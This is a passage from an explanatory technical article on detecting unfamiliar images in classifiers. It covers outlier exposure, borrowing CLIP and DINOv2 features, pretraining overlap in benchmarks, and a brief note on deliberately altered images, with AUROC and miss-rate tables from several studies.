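A network trained on more varied classes should learn more features whose absence can show that an object is new. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 known and 10 new classes from CIFAR-100 and trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. With scores based only on the logits of the 10 known classes, the extra training classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose only from 0.540 to 0.588. CIFAR-100 consists of groups of five related classes, so the 80 extra classes almost certainly included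 some related to the new ones.

### Training with sample outliers

The extra classes in that experiment had labels of their own. In outlier exposure, the developer instead collects images that belong to none of the known classes and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. The loss is

loss = *L*(familiar images, true labels) + α *L*(outliers, equal probabilities)

where *L* is the usual classification loss and α weights the outliers.

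Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 this way, with small ImageNet photographs as the outliers. It detected most of the unfamiliar collections better than an ordinary network did, but not MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other collections or had added noise, blur or similar damage. A developer who wants the classifier to cope with fog or a new camera would therefore get better rejection but more wrong labels.

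A small number of outliers can be enough. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) treated one class at a time as familiar and trained an ordinary two-class network to separate it from random photographs, which served as the outliers. On 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 outliers were enough to beat the best earlier method, which had reached an AUROC of 0.916. With fewer than about 32, a network trained to gather the familiar images around one point worked better than the two-class network because it depended less on the outliers.

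The choice of outliers matters more when few are used in training. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the single most and least helpful outlier for each of ten ImageNet classes. The one-class network's average AUROC was 0.793 when trained with the best outlier and 0.392 with the worst. The network also needed more outliers when the familiar data contained many classes, as a classifier's training data do.

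Random photographs help little as training outliers when the anomalies are subtle. On a collection of factory products with small defects, training with ImageNet outliers gave an AUROC of about 0.70, while specialized methods reached about 0.99. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that detectors trained with labeled outliers tend to perform best, but need complete, relevant and accurately labeled data.

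### Borrowing features from a larger network

Another remedy is to take the features from a network trained on far more data than the classifier, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. Such a network may represent wings and engines even if the developer's classifier learned only from cats and dogs.

Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP without any training images, by comparing each image with two captions. If *a* is its similarity to "a photo of a cat" and *b* its similarity to "a photo of something", the outlier score is

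score(*x*) = *e*^(100*b*) / (*e*^(100*a*) + *e*^(100*b*))

An image with similarities of 0.27 and 0.22 scores 0.007, and one with 0.20 and 0.22 scores 0.88. The table compares this method's average AUROC with that of trained networks, again with one familiar class at a time. Deep SVDD, in the first results column, trains a network to map familiar images close to a center and uses no outliers.

| Images | Deep SVDD | Network trained with outliers | CLIP, no training | CLIP trained with outliers |
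|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.611 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Bird species | 0.590 | 0.841 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Textures | 0.568 | 0.733 | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.947 |
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.590 | 0.960 |

CLIP did better than the specially trained networks on everything except handwritten digits, where it was barely better than chance. The bird species result is the most impressive because all the new classes are birds too.

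The task is harder when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are the familiar data. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that nearest neighbors on DINOv2 features missed 28.3% of unfamiliar images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate. A method that compares CLIP's image features with the class names missed 42.7%. The DINOv2 detector missed 5.7% of the images from iNaturalist but 43.3% of the scenes from Places. These figures don't measure how well an Isolation Forest would do on the same features.

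Li and colleagues found that larger networks do better, but only gradually. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax test missed 77.4% of images with a 50-layer ResNet and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network. With that DINOv2 network, the oracle's error was still above 0.05, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle.

Yang and colleagues' experiments show most clearly where pretrained features help. They tested DINOv2 both as released and after fine-tuning it to classify the familiar images. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the ten narrow collections.

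| Detector | Images from other fields | Held-out classes from the same field |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors, DINOv2 as released | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Nearest neighbors, fine-tuned DINOv2 | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| Both in sequence | 3.2% | 65.2% |

Fine-tuning made the features better at separating similar classes but worse at recognizing images from other fields, as the theory predicts. The combined system first rejects images whose original features are far from the training data, then applies the second detector to the fine-tuned features. It recovers most of the ability to recognize images from other fields but still misses nearly two thirds of the new classes from the same field.

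Setting the filter's threshold to discard 1% of the training images didn't work for an eleventh collection, which contained images of rocks. With a fine-tuned ResNet as the second stage, the system failed to reject 52.5% of images from other fields. Yang and colleagues blame outliers in the training data, including a photograph of a marble countertop, for pushing the threshold far too high. Discarding 2% of the training images instead lowered the failure rate to 27.9%.

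### Had the larger network already seen the object?

An object can count as new in a benchmark because the classifier was not trained on it, even if the underlying network was pretrained on thousands of examples. This can still be a reasonable test, since an airplane is new to a cat-and-dog classifier and a developer can make good use of a network that recognizes airplanes. But results on such a benchmark may not carry over to objects that were also missing from the pretraining data, such as a newly discovered insect.

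Li and colleagues found a sign of this effect among 54 networks. Some had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD's images, before their final training on the usual 1,000 classes. These networks were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others with nearly the same accuracy.

Liznerski and colleagues raise the same concern about CLIP. They note that its developers removed images that overlapped with the test collections and found that average performance hardly dropped. That check addresses repeated images, but CLIP could still have learned about airplanes from other photographs of them.

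Yang and colleagues tested DINOv2 on images that they assumed were not in its pretraining set, with slides of colon tissue as the familiar data and chest X-rays as the unfamiliar data. A nearest-neighbor detector missed only 0.1% of the X-rays, so DINOv2 can apparently separate two kinds of images that it wasn't trained on. However, X-rays and tissue slides look very different. When the unfamiliar images were held-out types of colon tissue, the same detector missed 67.4%.

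### Deliberately altered images

Someone may also alter an image on purpose to mislead a classifier. This is a separate problem because they can choose changes that also defeat the detector. Dietterich and Guyer expect it would be easy to hide a new object by making it look familiar to the network.

In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) tried an Isolation Forest as a simple way to detect when someone has altered the handful of labeled images from which a few-shot classifier learns a new class. The forest worked well in some settings and failed in others. Tan and colleagues used altered images to choose its number of trees, which ranged from 4 for one classifier to 1,000 for another, so a forest tuned only on familiar images might have done worse.
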